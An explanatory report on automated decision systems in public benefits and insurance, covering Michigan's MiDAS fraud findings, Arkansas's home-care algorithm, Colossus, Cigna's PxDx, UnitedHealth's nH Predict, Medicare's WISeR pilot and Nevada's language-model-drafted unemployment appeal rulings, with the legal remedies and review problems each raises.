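Once reviewers had identified a bad rule, they could apply the correction widely. They overturned every fraud finding that relied on a failure to answer the agency's questions. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency progress report on cases with some staff involvement, attributed 72 percent of reversals to wage averaging. The Department of Labor had disallowed that method, so reviewers reversed these findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures. People still had to go through tens of thousands of files to make the corrections. The agency said it was refunding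 more than $20.8 million.

The system's logs also helped the claimants' lawyers. For each stage of a case, MiDAS recorded either an employee's name or the word "batch", which meant the software had moved the case forward. An agency witness said an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk. But the log listed "batch" for the final stages, which were completed within seconds, between 8 pm and 1 am.

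Knowing which rules were wrong did not get compensation for everyone. The district court refused to let the five claimants represent everyone MiDAS had found guilty, because different faults had harmed different people and some had received notice. It thought a group action might suit people found guilty only because they had not returned the questionnaire, but it considered the named claimants in that position unsuitable representatives. In a California case, by contrast, a federal court allowed a group action over one automated fraud filter (*Order Granting Class Certification*, 2025). Bank of America had allegedly used the filter as its sole reason for refusing benefit cardholders' claims about cash-machine transactions.

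Grant Bauserman brought a separate case in Michigan's own courts. The agency had demanded $19,910 from him and taken his tax refund even though he had appealed on time. It later declared its findings void and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held, four to three, that people could seek damages from the state for such violations of its constitution. An earlier ruling had excluded a claimant who had not sued within six months of losing property. The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,000 people shared the money (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

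Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer. It replaced MiDAS on 9 November 2026. The new system is meant to automate routine work and leave staff more time for complex claims (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*).

### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of help disabled people received with tasks such as dressing and bathing. In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services merged two programmes under Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, into ARChoices. The department began setting hours with a method called Resource Utilization Groups. The programme served about 8,800 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

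The method started with a standard assessment of the person's health and abilities. Software used the answers to put the person in a group with supposedly similar needs, and the group determined the hours. Two people with very different lives could therefore receive the same number of hours, and a small change in one answer could move someone to another group.

Litigation revealed that the software did not always apply even these rules correctly. The technology site The Verge reported in 2018 that the vendor had used a version that did not account for diabetes problems, and that an error in coding cerebral palsy had produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly lowering their hours. Suppose one group gets 160 hours a month and another gets 120, and a diagnosis should place people in the first. If the code ignores the diagnosis, everyone who depends on it to qualify for the first group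 loses 40 hours, even if their assessments are accurate.

Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who has Alzheimer's disease, challenged cuts to their hours in federal court in 2016. Seven recipients sued in state court in January 2017, alleging that the switch had cut hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary restraining order in their favour.

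On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ordered the department to stop using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule for it, because the department had not given the public adequate notice in 2016. The order therefore did not depend on proof that anyone's hours were wrong. A week later he ordered the department to stop again. He then held it in contempt for violating the first order, as Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*.

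The department could not simply return to the old system. The federal Medicaid agency wrote that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. A legislative subcommittee later approved rules for the algorithm, although the subcommittee's chairman said it was "not the system we want". The lawsuit had forced the state to open the algorithm to public scrutiny, but publishing it and coding it correctly would not make its groups a good measure of the care people need.

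### The same inquiries with a language model

A language model could have made some of these decisions better by reading a claimant's explanation instead of treating "I needed the money" as a confession, and it could have written a clearer notice. But a clear notice satisfies *Goldberg* only if it gives the real reason, so the weak connection between a model's decision and its explanation would matter here as much as it does in lending.

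Lawyers would also have had to investigate differently.

| Question | Evidence from a rule engine | Evidence from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What counted against the person? | The rules and the recorded facts | The prompt, any policy text supplied, the person's file and the output |
| Did a person make the decision? | A log of staff and software actions | The same kind of log, if the agency kept one |
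| Was the reasoning unlawful? | Compare the rule with the law | Test altered files and examine many past decisions |
| Who else did the error affect? | Search for cases that met the faulty condition | Find similar files, then rerun or review each one |

In Michigan, lawyers' ability to find the faulty assumption would have depended on where the agency put it. If ordinary software had averaged the wages before passing them to the model, or the prompt had included an instruction to average them, lawyers could have found the rule as easily as in MiDAS. They could also have found an instruction to treat silence as fraud. Lawyers should therefore request the prompt, the code around the model, the model version, settings, test results and records of changes.

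Suppose instead that the model received only quarterly wage totals and sometimes treated the claimant as having worked throughout the quarter. No document would contain that assumption. Lawyers could test for it by giving the model pairs of files, identical except that one included a weekly breakdown. If the model flagged fraud much more often without the breakdown, they would have good evidence of the fault. They could then search the agency's records for every case with only quarterly wages.

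That search would find people the error might have affected, but it would not show whose decision depended on it. MiDAS found claimants guilty for not replying under a written rule that applied to everyone who did not reply. But the model might treat a missing reply as suspicious in one file and ignore it in another. Rerunning the cases might not show whose decision depended on the error either, especially if the vendor had withdrawn the original version of the model.

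Lawyers could still prove that the system was unreliable. If experts reviewed a random sample of 200 fraud findings and considered 170 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 85 percent, with a margin of about 5 percentage points. That might be enough reason for a court or an agency to suspend every finding. But the sample would not identify which of the other findings were wrong, so the agency would have to cancel them all or review them individually. Michigan also reviewed its cases individually, but its reviewers knew which rules to look for.

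The Arkansas errors would have been harder to isolate if a language model had set the hours. With a rule engine, an engineer can restore the missing diagnosis, rerun every stored assessment and list the people whose hours change. A language model would have no missing line of code to restore. Lawyers could add the diagnosis to many files, or remove it, and measure the average change in hours, but that would not establish how many hours a particular person should have received.

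Judge Griffen's order also raises a problem with public comment on language models. Arkansas could publish the conditions for each group and the hours attached to it, and recipients could object before the state used them. If it published a prompt telling a language model to award "appropriate" hours, the public could comment on the prompt but couldn't tell how much care anyone would get. The state might also struggle to persuade the federal Medicaid agency that a model whose answers varied was less subjective than a nurse. In Nevada, a language model drafts unemployment appeal decisions, and a person is supposed to check them.

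## Insurance claims: from rule-based software to language models

Insurers used software on claims long before language models, and most disputes about it have concerned the role of the employee who signs the decision. Colossus suggested what an injury was worth, PxDx flagged medical bills for doctors to reject, and nH Predict estimated how long a patient would need care after leaving hospital. The insurers said an employee made each decision, and regulators, reporters and courts had to work out how much the employee had really decided. Language models are now entering claims departments in similar supporting roles, under disclosure requirements written for insurers that can name the rule behind a denial.

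### Colossus and the choice of past claims

Allstate used Colossus, an expert system for valuing injuries, to guide settlement offers to people hurt in car accidents. An adjuster entered the injuries, the treatment and any lasting impairment, and the program's rules turned these entries into severity points. The insurer set the dollar value of a point using past claims it had selected.

In a hypothetical case, an injury earns 40 points. If the selected claims imply $250 a point, the suggested settlement is $10,000. If the insurer leaves out its more generous settlements and a point falls to $200, the suggested settlement is $8,000. The injury rules are the same, so someone who read only those rules would miss the difference.

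State regulators examined Allstate's use of Colossus for 18 months and in October 2010 announced a $10 million settlement with 45 states (Claims Journal, 2010). The regulators obtained data on nearly 2 million injury claims and reviewed more than a million pages of documents, according to CLM, an association for claims professionals. Several of the faults they found were in the past claims. Examiners saw "too much subjectivity" in the choice of claims to include, according to the trade site ProgramBusiness. PropertyCasualty360 (2010) adds that Allstate's use of Colossus did not always account for regional differences or reflect recent settlements.

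Allstate agreed to tell claimants when it might use Colossus, to audit the program more closely and to tell adjusters clearly that they could depart from its figure. Automotive Fleet reported that the company also agreed not to reward adjusters for settling claims near that figure. This matters because adjusters whose pay depends on matching the program are not free to disagree with it.

New York's insurance superintendent said the examiners had found no systemic underpayment. The Consumer Federation of America disputed this and accused the regulators of ignoring evidence that Allstate had deliberately cut payments. Outsiders could not easily check who was right, because the agreement restricted distribution of the findings and other states had to return Allstate's materials to regulators in Illinois. Michigan's insurance regulator, DIFS, examined Allstate's handling of claims in 2012 and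 found that the company did not give claimants copies of their Colossus evaluations.

### Denials in batches at Cigna

A medical bill carries one code for the patient's diagnosis and another for the test or treatment. PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, is Cigna's list of the diagnoses for which it accepts certain procedures. As former employees describe it, the rule is:

pay if the diagnosis is on the list for that procedure; otherwise send the claim to a doctor for denial

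ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal company documents that Cigna's doctors used this method to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at that average speed. Former employees said the doctors did not open patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials in ten seconds.

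PxDx is about as simple as a rule engine can be. Anyone with the list could check a denial and explain it in one sentence: Cigna does not accept this test for this diagnosis. But when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, the letter he received, signed by a medical director, said the test was not "medically necessary".

He appealed, and another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which only a test could have documented. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. External reviewers decide only the case before them, so the ruling corrected only his bill. Cigna could have searched its records for every other claim denied over the same pair of codes.

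Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims. It denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after patients have received care, though they may still face a bill.

Alan Muney, who developed the system, defended it on grounds of cost. An ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had been paying small claims that it thought it had a right to refuse, and the list made refusing them cheap. Muney argued that reviewing each of these claims by hand would require many more doctors, whose pay would add to the cost of medicine, and that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care.

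His argument holds only if the list is right for almost every patient or appeals catch the exceptions. In 2014 Cigna added a nerve test to the list, expecting to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Cigna also estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Many patients with a good case will not spend hours disputing a sum that small.

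Two Cigna members filed a class action in California in 2023, The Hospitalist reported. They accused the company of failing to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

### A prediction about nursing care at UnitedHealth

nH Predict neither matches codes nor writes text. It is a statistical model that uses the records of earlier patients to estimate how long someone will need care after hospital, for example in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used it for members of Medicare Advantage, the private plans that older Americans can choose instead of traditional Medicare. The families of two members who had died sued in 2023. They allege that the tool overrode doctors' judgment and led the company to deny care wrongly, according to Becker’s in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

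Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, says the tool does not make coverage decisions. It told Becker's that staff use the tool to advise families and care providers on what help a patient may need (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). Optum says coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

Potter (2026), a former insurance executive, noted in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that social media posts still repeat the claim that the model has a 90 percent error rate. In the complaint, that figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials could be much lower.

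Federal law preempted several of the families' legal claims. The remaining ones rest on UnitedHealth's coverage documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The central question is therefore who made the decisions, and the accuracy of the predictions matters only indirectly.

In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota told UnitedHealth to give the families' lawyers documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors. The company must also produce records of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool, and of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care. But UnitedHealth may withhold the model's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines, which the magistrate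 judge did not consider relevant to a contract dispute. The case could therefore end without anyone outside the company examining how the model turned a patient's record into a number of days.

The magistrate judge also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the families' account, but the company adopted the contractor and the model together, so the model was not necessarily the cause.

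No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the families have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on insurance rates filed with regulators. The families argue in their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that it is too late to add one.

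### What a patient can demand after a denial

People with health insurance through a private employer can demand more than a refused borrower can. Their rights come from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefits, and a Department of Labor regulation, 29 CFR 2560.503-1. When a health plan denies a claim, its notice must include:

- the specific reasons for the denial
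- the plan provisions behind it
- any further information the patient could supply, and why the plan needs it
- the steps and deadlines for an appeal
- any internal rule, guideline or protocol that the plan relied on, or an offer to send it free of charge
- if the plan considered the care medically unnecessary, the clinical reasoning applied to this patient, or an offer to provide it free of charge

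A patient has at least 180 days to appeal to the plan. The person who decides the appeal must review the claim afresh, and can't be the person who denied it or that person's subordinate. If the dispute involves medical judgment, the reviewer must consult a suitable health professional. The patient can also ask for all relevant documents, including any generated while staff were deciding the claim, even if nobody relied on them.

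If the plan still refuses to pay, the patient can take a dispute over medical judgment to an independent external reviewer, whose decision binds the plan. The Affordable Care Act added this right and used ERISA's appeal rules as the basis for a minimum standard across private health insurance, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research group.

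Few people use their right to appeal. Customers appealed about 0.2 percent of the more than 49 million denials in federal data for 2021, according to PBS News Hour. In 2023, people with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1 percent of denials, and insurers upheld 56 percent of the denials appealed. Medicare Advantage members and their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of refused requests for prior authorisation that year, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of the refusals appealed.

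At the Medicare Advantage rates, 1,000 refusals lead to about 117 appeals and 96 reversals. The 883 refusals that nobody appeals are probably correct more often than the appealed ones. But if one in five of them was wrong, about 177 wrong refusals would stand, nearly twice the number reversed.

Language models could change these numbers by making appeals easier to write. KFF notes that patients and doctors already use generative AI to draft appeal letters from medical records, plan documents and clinical guidelines. If an appeal takes five minutes, an insurer can no longer assume that only 5 percent of people will file one.

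### Language models in claims departments

The best-known uses of language models by insurers do not let a model deny a claim. Allianz's Project Nemo, which began in Australia in July 2025, handles claims of up to A$500 for food that spoiled in power cuts after storms. Seven AI agents divide the work of checking whether the policy covers the loss, comparing the claim with weather records, looking for signs of fraud, calculating the payment and summarising the file. An Allianz employee then makes the final payment decision. Most of the facts are easy to check, such as whether there was a storm in the customer's area that day, and a mistake costs at most A$500.

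Allstate said in 2025 that OpenAI's models drafted most of its emails to claimants and that its representatives checked them before sending. The models don't decide anything here, but they can still distort the record of a decision. If a model turns an adjuster's blunt note into a smoother explanation that leaves out the real reason for the decision, the claimant will dispute the wrong point.

Other systems only extract facts, a use that health insurers also reported in the NAIC's survey. Innovaccer, a contractor that reviews requests for Medicare in Ohio, told doctors it had tuned its AI to find specific information in patients' charts, according to slides published by the Ohio State Medical Association (2026). The slides do not specify the kind of AI.

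An extraction error can make a correct rule produce the wrong result, as with the misread savings figure in the benefits example. Suppose a plan covers an injection only after six weeks of physiotherapy, and the software misses the page that records the physiotherapy. A reviewer who sees only the extracted facts will agree with the refusal, while one who opens the chart can catch the error. Some developers instead use language models to translate coverage policies into logic that ordinary software can apply.

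### The internal rule behind a generated denial

The Department of Labor's regulation is easy to apply to PxDx because the internal rule is the list, and the patient can ask for the entry that led to the denial. It is less obvious what the insurer would have to send if it used a language model.

Suppose a patient asks for 20 sessions of physiotherapy after a knee operation. The insurer gives a language model the medical record, the plan's definition of medical necessity and the instruction "Approve up to 12 sessions unless the record shows slow progress." The model recommends refusing the last eight sessions, and a doctor signs the denial.

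The instruction about 12 sessions is an internal rule, because the insurer wrote it down and used it to decide the claim. A clinical guideline that the software retrieved and added to the prompt would count too. The patient can demand both, then argue that the record does show slow progress or that the limit conflicts with the plan.

If the prompt left out that instruction and asked only whether the sessions are medically necessary, the model might still refuse most requests for more than 12 sessions because of patterns it learned in training. The insurer could truthfully reply that it has no written rule beyond the plan's definition of medical necessity. The patient would face a limit that nobody had written, and the insurer would have a reason to keep its prompts vague.

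The insurer's test results might help the patient, but the model's weights would not. If the insurer knows from testing that the model refuses 90 percent of requests above 12 sessions, the patient can argue that the insurer has knowingly adopted the limit. The regulation covers any "similar criterion" as well as formal rules. If the insurer gave the model past decisions as examples, the patient would also want to know who chose them. The examiners asked the same question about Colossus.

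The right to relevant documents may be more useful than the notice. It probably covers the prompt, the model's draft and any reasoning the model wrote out, even if the doctor ignored them. But these arguments rest on the wording of the regulation, and KFF points out that the government has not yet issued guidance on what ERISA's requirement of a "full and fair" review means when a plan uses AI.

The doctor who signs the denial could solve much of the problem by reading the chart, forming a view and writing down the grounds for it. The patient would then get the real reason for the denial, whatever led the model to its recommendation. If the doctor instead approves the model's paragraph in two seconds, the explanation may not match anyone's reasoning. Much therefore depends on how carefully people review machine drafts, which is also an issue in Nevada's unemployment appeals.

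### State laws on automated denials

A growing number of states have passed laws on AI in decisions about medical necessity. KFF's survey of laws enacted by 28 April 2026 gives these examples.

| State | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Illinois | Only a "clinical peer" may deny care as medically unnecessary, and an automated process cannot be the sole basis |
| Alabama | Insurers that use AI for prior authorisation must base decisions on the patient's clinical history and circumstances |
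| Utah | Those using AI in these reviews must disclose it to the public, the regulator, their network's doctors and hospitals, and each member |
| California | Insurers must periodically assess and revise AI tools to make them as accurate as possible |
| Texas | The insurance commissioner may inspect a reviewer's use of automated systems at any time |
| Washington | AI tools must be applied fairly and must not discriminate against members |

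Requiring a doctor to issue every denial might not have stopped PxDx, because a doctor signed each one. A ban on denials based solely on software is stricter, but regulators still need evidence of what the doctor did. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with the state's existing law. To show that a doctor was rubber-stamping, the regulator would need to know how long each review took, whether the doctor opened the file and how often the doctor disagreed with the software. It would also want to know whether disagreeing affected the doctor's pay, as the regulators did at Allstate and the families' lawyers do at UnitedHealth.

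The state laws also leave large gaps. ERISA generally exempts health plans from state insurance law when the employer pays the claims itself, and most workers with employer coverage are in such plans. Almost all the state laws concern medical necessity, so they may not cover a denial made because the plan excludes a treatment altogether. The Trump administration has also asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws, although it says states should keep their general power to protect consumers.

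Federal rules bar Medicare Advantage plans from denying care as medically unnecessary using an algorithm that ignores the patient's circumstances, and require a health professional to review each such denial. In Medicaid managed care, federal rules require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make the decision to deny a service. Many insurers also pledged in 2025 that medical professionals would review prior authorisation refusals made on clinical grounds.

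These rules mostly restrict denials and leave insurers free to automate approvals. That preserves speed, the benefit insurers stress most. UnitedHealthcare told ProPublica that its technology allows "fast, efficient and streamlined coverage decisions", and a patient whose treatment is approved instantly has little reason to object. But automated approvals can waste money, and the federal government is now paying companies to find that waste.

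### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation, although private plans use it routinely, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026). On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year trial, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers more than a dozen kinds of treatment that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as spinal steroid injections and electrical nerve stimulators.

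A technology company in each state reviews the requests with the help of AI. According to CMS's fact sheet for providers, the company's clinicians review any request before the company refuses it. A doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times. The doctor can also provide the treatment anyway and bill Medicare, but the formal right to appeal begins only if Medicare denies that bill, according to the National Law Review. A patient who cannot risk having to pay may therefore never reach an appeal.

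WISeR pays the companies a share of the spending they avert. CMS's rules allow payment for a refusal if the request did not meet Medicare's criteria and nobody later overturned the decision. Poor quality scores reduce a company's payment by only 5 to 10 percent, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS. Regulators, by contrast, made Allstate promise not to reward adjusters for following Colossus.

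Hanson reported in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS letters from the first three months described basic failures. Genzeon, the contractor in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit was three days. Zyter had sent no decision letters in Arizona. Doctors in Washington complained that Virtix Health had sent blank or incomplete letters. Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes, while Zyter blamed technical problems and a compressed timetable.

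Little of this is evidence about the quality of the AI. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* traces some of the delays to a partly working web portal in Ohio and mismatched billing in Arizona. Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that it would approve every Ohio request automatically until its software was ready. But a patient who receives a blank letter has nothing to contest, whether a model, a rule or a doctor made the decision.

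Tahir (2026) reported in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that officials say prior authorisation reduces fraud and controls costs, while doctors and patients have described the Medicare trial as "horrendous". Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that had taken about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval.

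In the first six months of WISeR, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 percent relative to other states, and other targeted services fell by about 20 percent, according to a study by Neprash and Barnett summarised in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). Services outside the programme did not change significantly. These figures suggest that WISeR reduces the care it targets, but they don't show how much of the lost care patients needed. Some of the drop may also reflect delays or doctors who gave up requesting approval. To separate these causes, researchers would have to check a sample of refused and abandoned requests against the patients' records.

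The public knows very little about how the AI reaches its recommendations, and the companies do not readily share even the refusal rates. Think Global Health reported that Humata Health, the contractor in Oklahoma, and Cohere Health in Texas both referred questions about the data to CMS. Doctors with an average approval rate of at least 80 percent have since been able to leave the process for one year from June, according to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* page.

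The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in May that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. It also found that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 along party lines against taking up a Democratic resolution to end WISeR, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a ban on funding the programme, but the bill containing the ban stalled. WISeR is still running under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

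## Unemployment appeals drafted by a language model in Nevada

An appeal gives a benefits agency a chance to discover that its first decision was wrong. Michelle Davison used one in Michigan to clear herself of a computer's fraud finding. Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) now has a Google model draft rulings on unemployment appeals, and a referee, the state employee who hears the appeal, must approve each one. Referees used to draft the rulings themselves, and had to work through the evidence to do so. Claimants may lose that scrutiny now that the model writes the drafts, though they lose no rule trace, because the model does not replace a rule engine.

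### From the hearing to a signed ruling

DETR began working with Google in September 2023, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, and state officials approved the contract in August 2024. That article and Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describe these steps:

1. The referee holds the hearing by video, and software transcribes it.
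2. The model receives the transcript and the documents that each side submitted.
3. Software retrieves relevant passages from a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals.
4. The model drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim.
5. The referee checks the draft and the law it cites, then signs it or revises it. If the referee disagrees with the draft, DETR investigates why.

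The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that two state workers take part in the process. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, says people must review everything the tool produces.

Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service*, the agency's entry for a 2025 technology award, lists judging witnesses' credibility among the tasks the tool frees referees to do. But the model often has to choose between conflicting accounts to recommend an outcome. If a claimant testifies that her supervisor told her not to come back, and the supervisor testifies that she quit, the draft has to adopt one account. The model works from a transcript, which doesn't record how the witnesses spoke. A referee who believed the other witness has to rewrite the findings as well as the result.

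Accounts differ on when the tool launched. In May 2025 Carl Stanfield, who runs DETR's technology, told Route Fifty that the tool was already in use and had made the process about four times faster. The award entry reported an equivalent cut in turnaround time, of up to 75 percent. But in March 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that disappointing accuracy had delayed the launch and that DETR would start using the tool in the coming weeks. The 2025 figures may therefore come from trials or limited use. *Lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (Lyle, 2026) reports that DETR had begun using the tool by early September 2026. The total price is $2.6 million, of which DETR had spent about $1.1 million by March 2026.

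### How much time the drafts save

In mid-2024 Stanfield said that referees took an average of three hours to review a hearing and write a decision, and that the model could produce a ruling within five minutes. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* quoted him calling the time saving "pretty phenomenal". By March 2026 the agency put the time without AI at 10 minutes to several hours, and said that checking a draft could add 10 to 30 minutes.

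| Ruling | Referee writes it | Referee checks a draft | Referee's time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest cases | 10 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes | None |
| Average case, by the 2024 estimate | 3 hours | 10 to 30 minutes | At least 2.5 hours |

State senator Skip Daly, a Democrat, doubts that the tool saves much if people still have to check its work. On these figures, he is right about simple cases but not long ones.

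However, the long cases are also the hardest to check. Hearings can last up to five hours. At 150 spoken words a minute, a five-hour hearing would produce a 45,000-word transcript, which takes about three hours to read at 250 words a minute. A referee who spends 30 minutes on the draft cannot have read the whole transcript. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants at hearings, told Gizmodo that the state will get the savings it wants only if the review is "very cursory".

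Stanfield's answer is that referees know what to look for because they conducted the hearing, and he expected them to need only three to five minutes. This gives them an advantage over the Cigna doctors who reportedly signed denials without opening the patient's file. That advantage is smaller when the referee has heard many other cases since, or when the outcome depends on a document that nobody discussed at the hearing.

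The backlog that first justified the project had mostly cleared before the launch. DETR had more than 40,000 pending appeals when Sewell took over in 2023 and fewer than 5,000 by September 2024, when the tool was still in testing. Claimants can also wait a long time for a hearing, and there is nothing to draft until it is held. Spears, in *Nevada's unemployment system back online with new upgrade*, described a woman who had waited months for hers. Faster drafting would help her only if DETR used the time referees saved to hold more hearings.

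### What 90 percent accuracy allows

Google's contract requires 90 percent of the tool's rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers. Sewell said the state wanted the actual rate to be a bit higher. DETR tested the tool on old appeals and found that it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents. Sewell told The Nevada Independent that the agency had fixed both faults, but that teaching the tool to rule accurately was "taking a lot longer than we thought".

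How reliable a fix is depends on the cause. If the software that passes documents to the model skipped some files, a programmer can correct it and confirm that every file now arrives. If the model received a document but didn't use it, DETR can only change the instructions or the model and run more tests.

Those tests need to be large. DETR had run "dozens" by September 2024. If 45 of 50 test rulings were correct, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 79 to 96 percent. The overall rate also doesn't show who bears the errors, since a tool that wrongly refuses 100 claimants in 1,000 meets the standard just as well as one that wrongly pays 100.

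A model that retrieves the law can still apply the wrong law. Gizmodo cited a Yale and Stanford study in which commercial legal research tools that also used retrieval gave incorrect or misleading answers to between 17 and 33 percent of questions. Those tools are now more than two years old and had to cover far more law than DETR's does, so the figures are a poor forecast of the error rate in Nevada.

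The database also has to be current. David Colborne, an IT manager and columnist, writes in The Nevada Independent's *You're mad at policy, not AI* that the legislature updates its online law library only every two years, so someone must find and add the changes made in between. If nobody does, the model could quote a superseded provision word for word, and the citation would look right. Colborne does not oppose using AI for appeals, but he complains that faster software leaves the rules unchanged, and they run to thousands of federal pages plus more than a hundred of Nevada's own. The number of rules is also a reason to use the tool, because it can find a provision that the referee has never seen.

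Suppose the tool just meets its standard and drafts 1,000 rulings. About 100 will be wrong. If referees catch 70 percent of the wrong drafts, a rate assumed here only for illustration, 30 wrong rulings go out:

wrong rulings issued = drafts × (1 − accuracy) × (1 − share of errors caught)

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 30

Whether 30 is too many depends on how often referees make errors when they write rulings without the tool. Amy Perez, who oversaw unemployment modernisation in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that agencies should use such tools only after establishing that they are at least as good as a human. The next table applies her test to referees working with the tool. The error rates for unaided referees are again assumptions.

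| Wrong rulings per 1,000 by referees alone | Share of the 100 wrong drafts that referees must catch to do as well |
|---|---|
| 20 | 80 percent |
| 50 | 50 percent |
| 80 | 20 percent |

The calculation leaves out correct drafts that referees make worse, but it still shows that the contract's 90 percent figure is not enough to determine whether the tool helps claimants. DETR would also need to know what share of wrong drafts referees catch and how often referees make errors when working alone. It could estimate that error rate by having other referees decide a sample of old appeals without seeing the original rulings.

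### Whether referees catch the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when the available evidence contradicts it. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, argues in The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster* that this bias will turn Nevada's review into a formality. He says the bias is well documented, including in government decisions, but cites no particular study. Even a good study from another setting would not measure how often referees who heard the witnesses themselves catch the model's errors.

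Michigan's failure is not a good guide to Nevada either, because Michigan's examiners followed the same decision trees as the software, whereas a Nevada referee has an independent view of the case, at least at the end of the hearing.

Referees' working conditions may matter more than their psychology. Driscoll expects a referee who keeps rejecting drafts to become known as the bottleneck. Michele Evermore, a former Labor Department official, worries about referees who are under pressure to clear a backlog and need only tick a box. Daly expects the change to be gradual: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." DETR investigates each disagreement, which should help it fix the tool but could also make it easier for referees to sign a doubtful draft than to change it.

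A referee can look up a cited statute in a minute. A missing document, the second of the two faults that DETR found in testing, is harder to notice because the draft can still read smoothly without it. For example, a claimant might submit a text message in which her manager cancelled her remaining shifts. If the draft contains a finding that she stopped turning up for work and omits the message, the referee has no cue on the page to look for it.

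A missed error produces no disagreement, so DETR cannot use its record of disagreements to count the errors referees miss. It could measure the catch rate by adding drafts with known errors to the referees' ordinary work and withdrawing them before they reach a claimant. If referees caught 35 of 50, the estimate would be 70 percent, with a plausible range of about 56 to 81 percent. DETR could also have referees write down the outcome and the main facts before they open the draft. This would take a few minutes per case and reveal disagreements that referees might not otherwise raise.

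The tool may improve rulings. Stanfield calls it "somewhat of a training tool", because it can show a referee law that is new to them. It may also include an exhibit that a tired referee would overlook. The award entry reports that consistency between cases has "significantly improved", but gives no figures. Rulings can also be consistent without being accurate. If the model misreads a provision every time and the referees sign its drafts, the rulings will agree, and the error may be harder to notice than occasional misreadings by individual referees, which would make their rulings differ.

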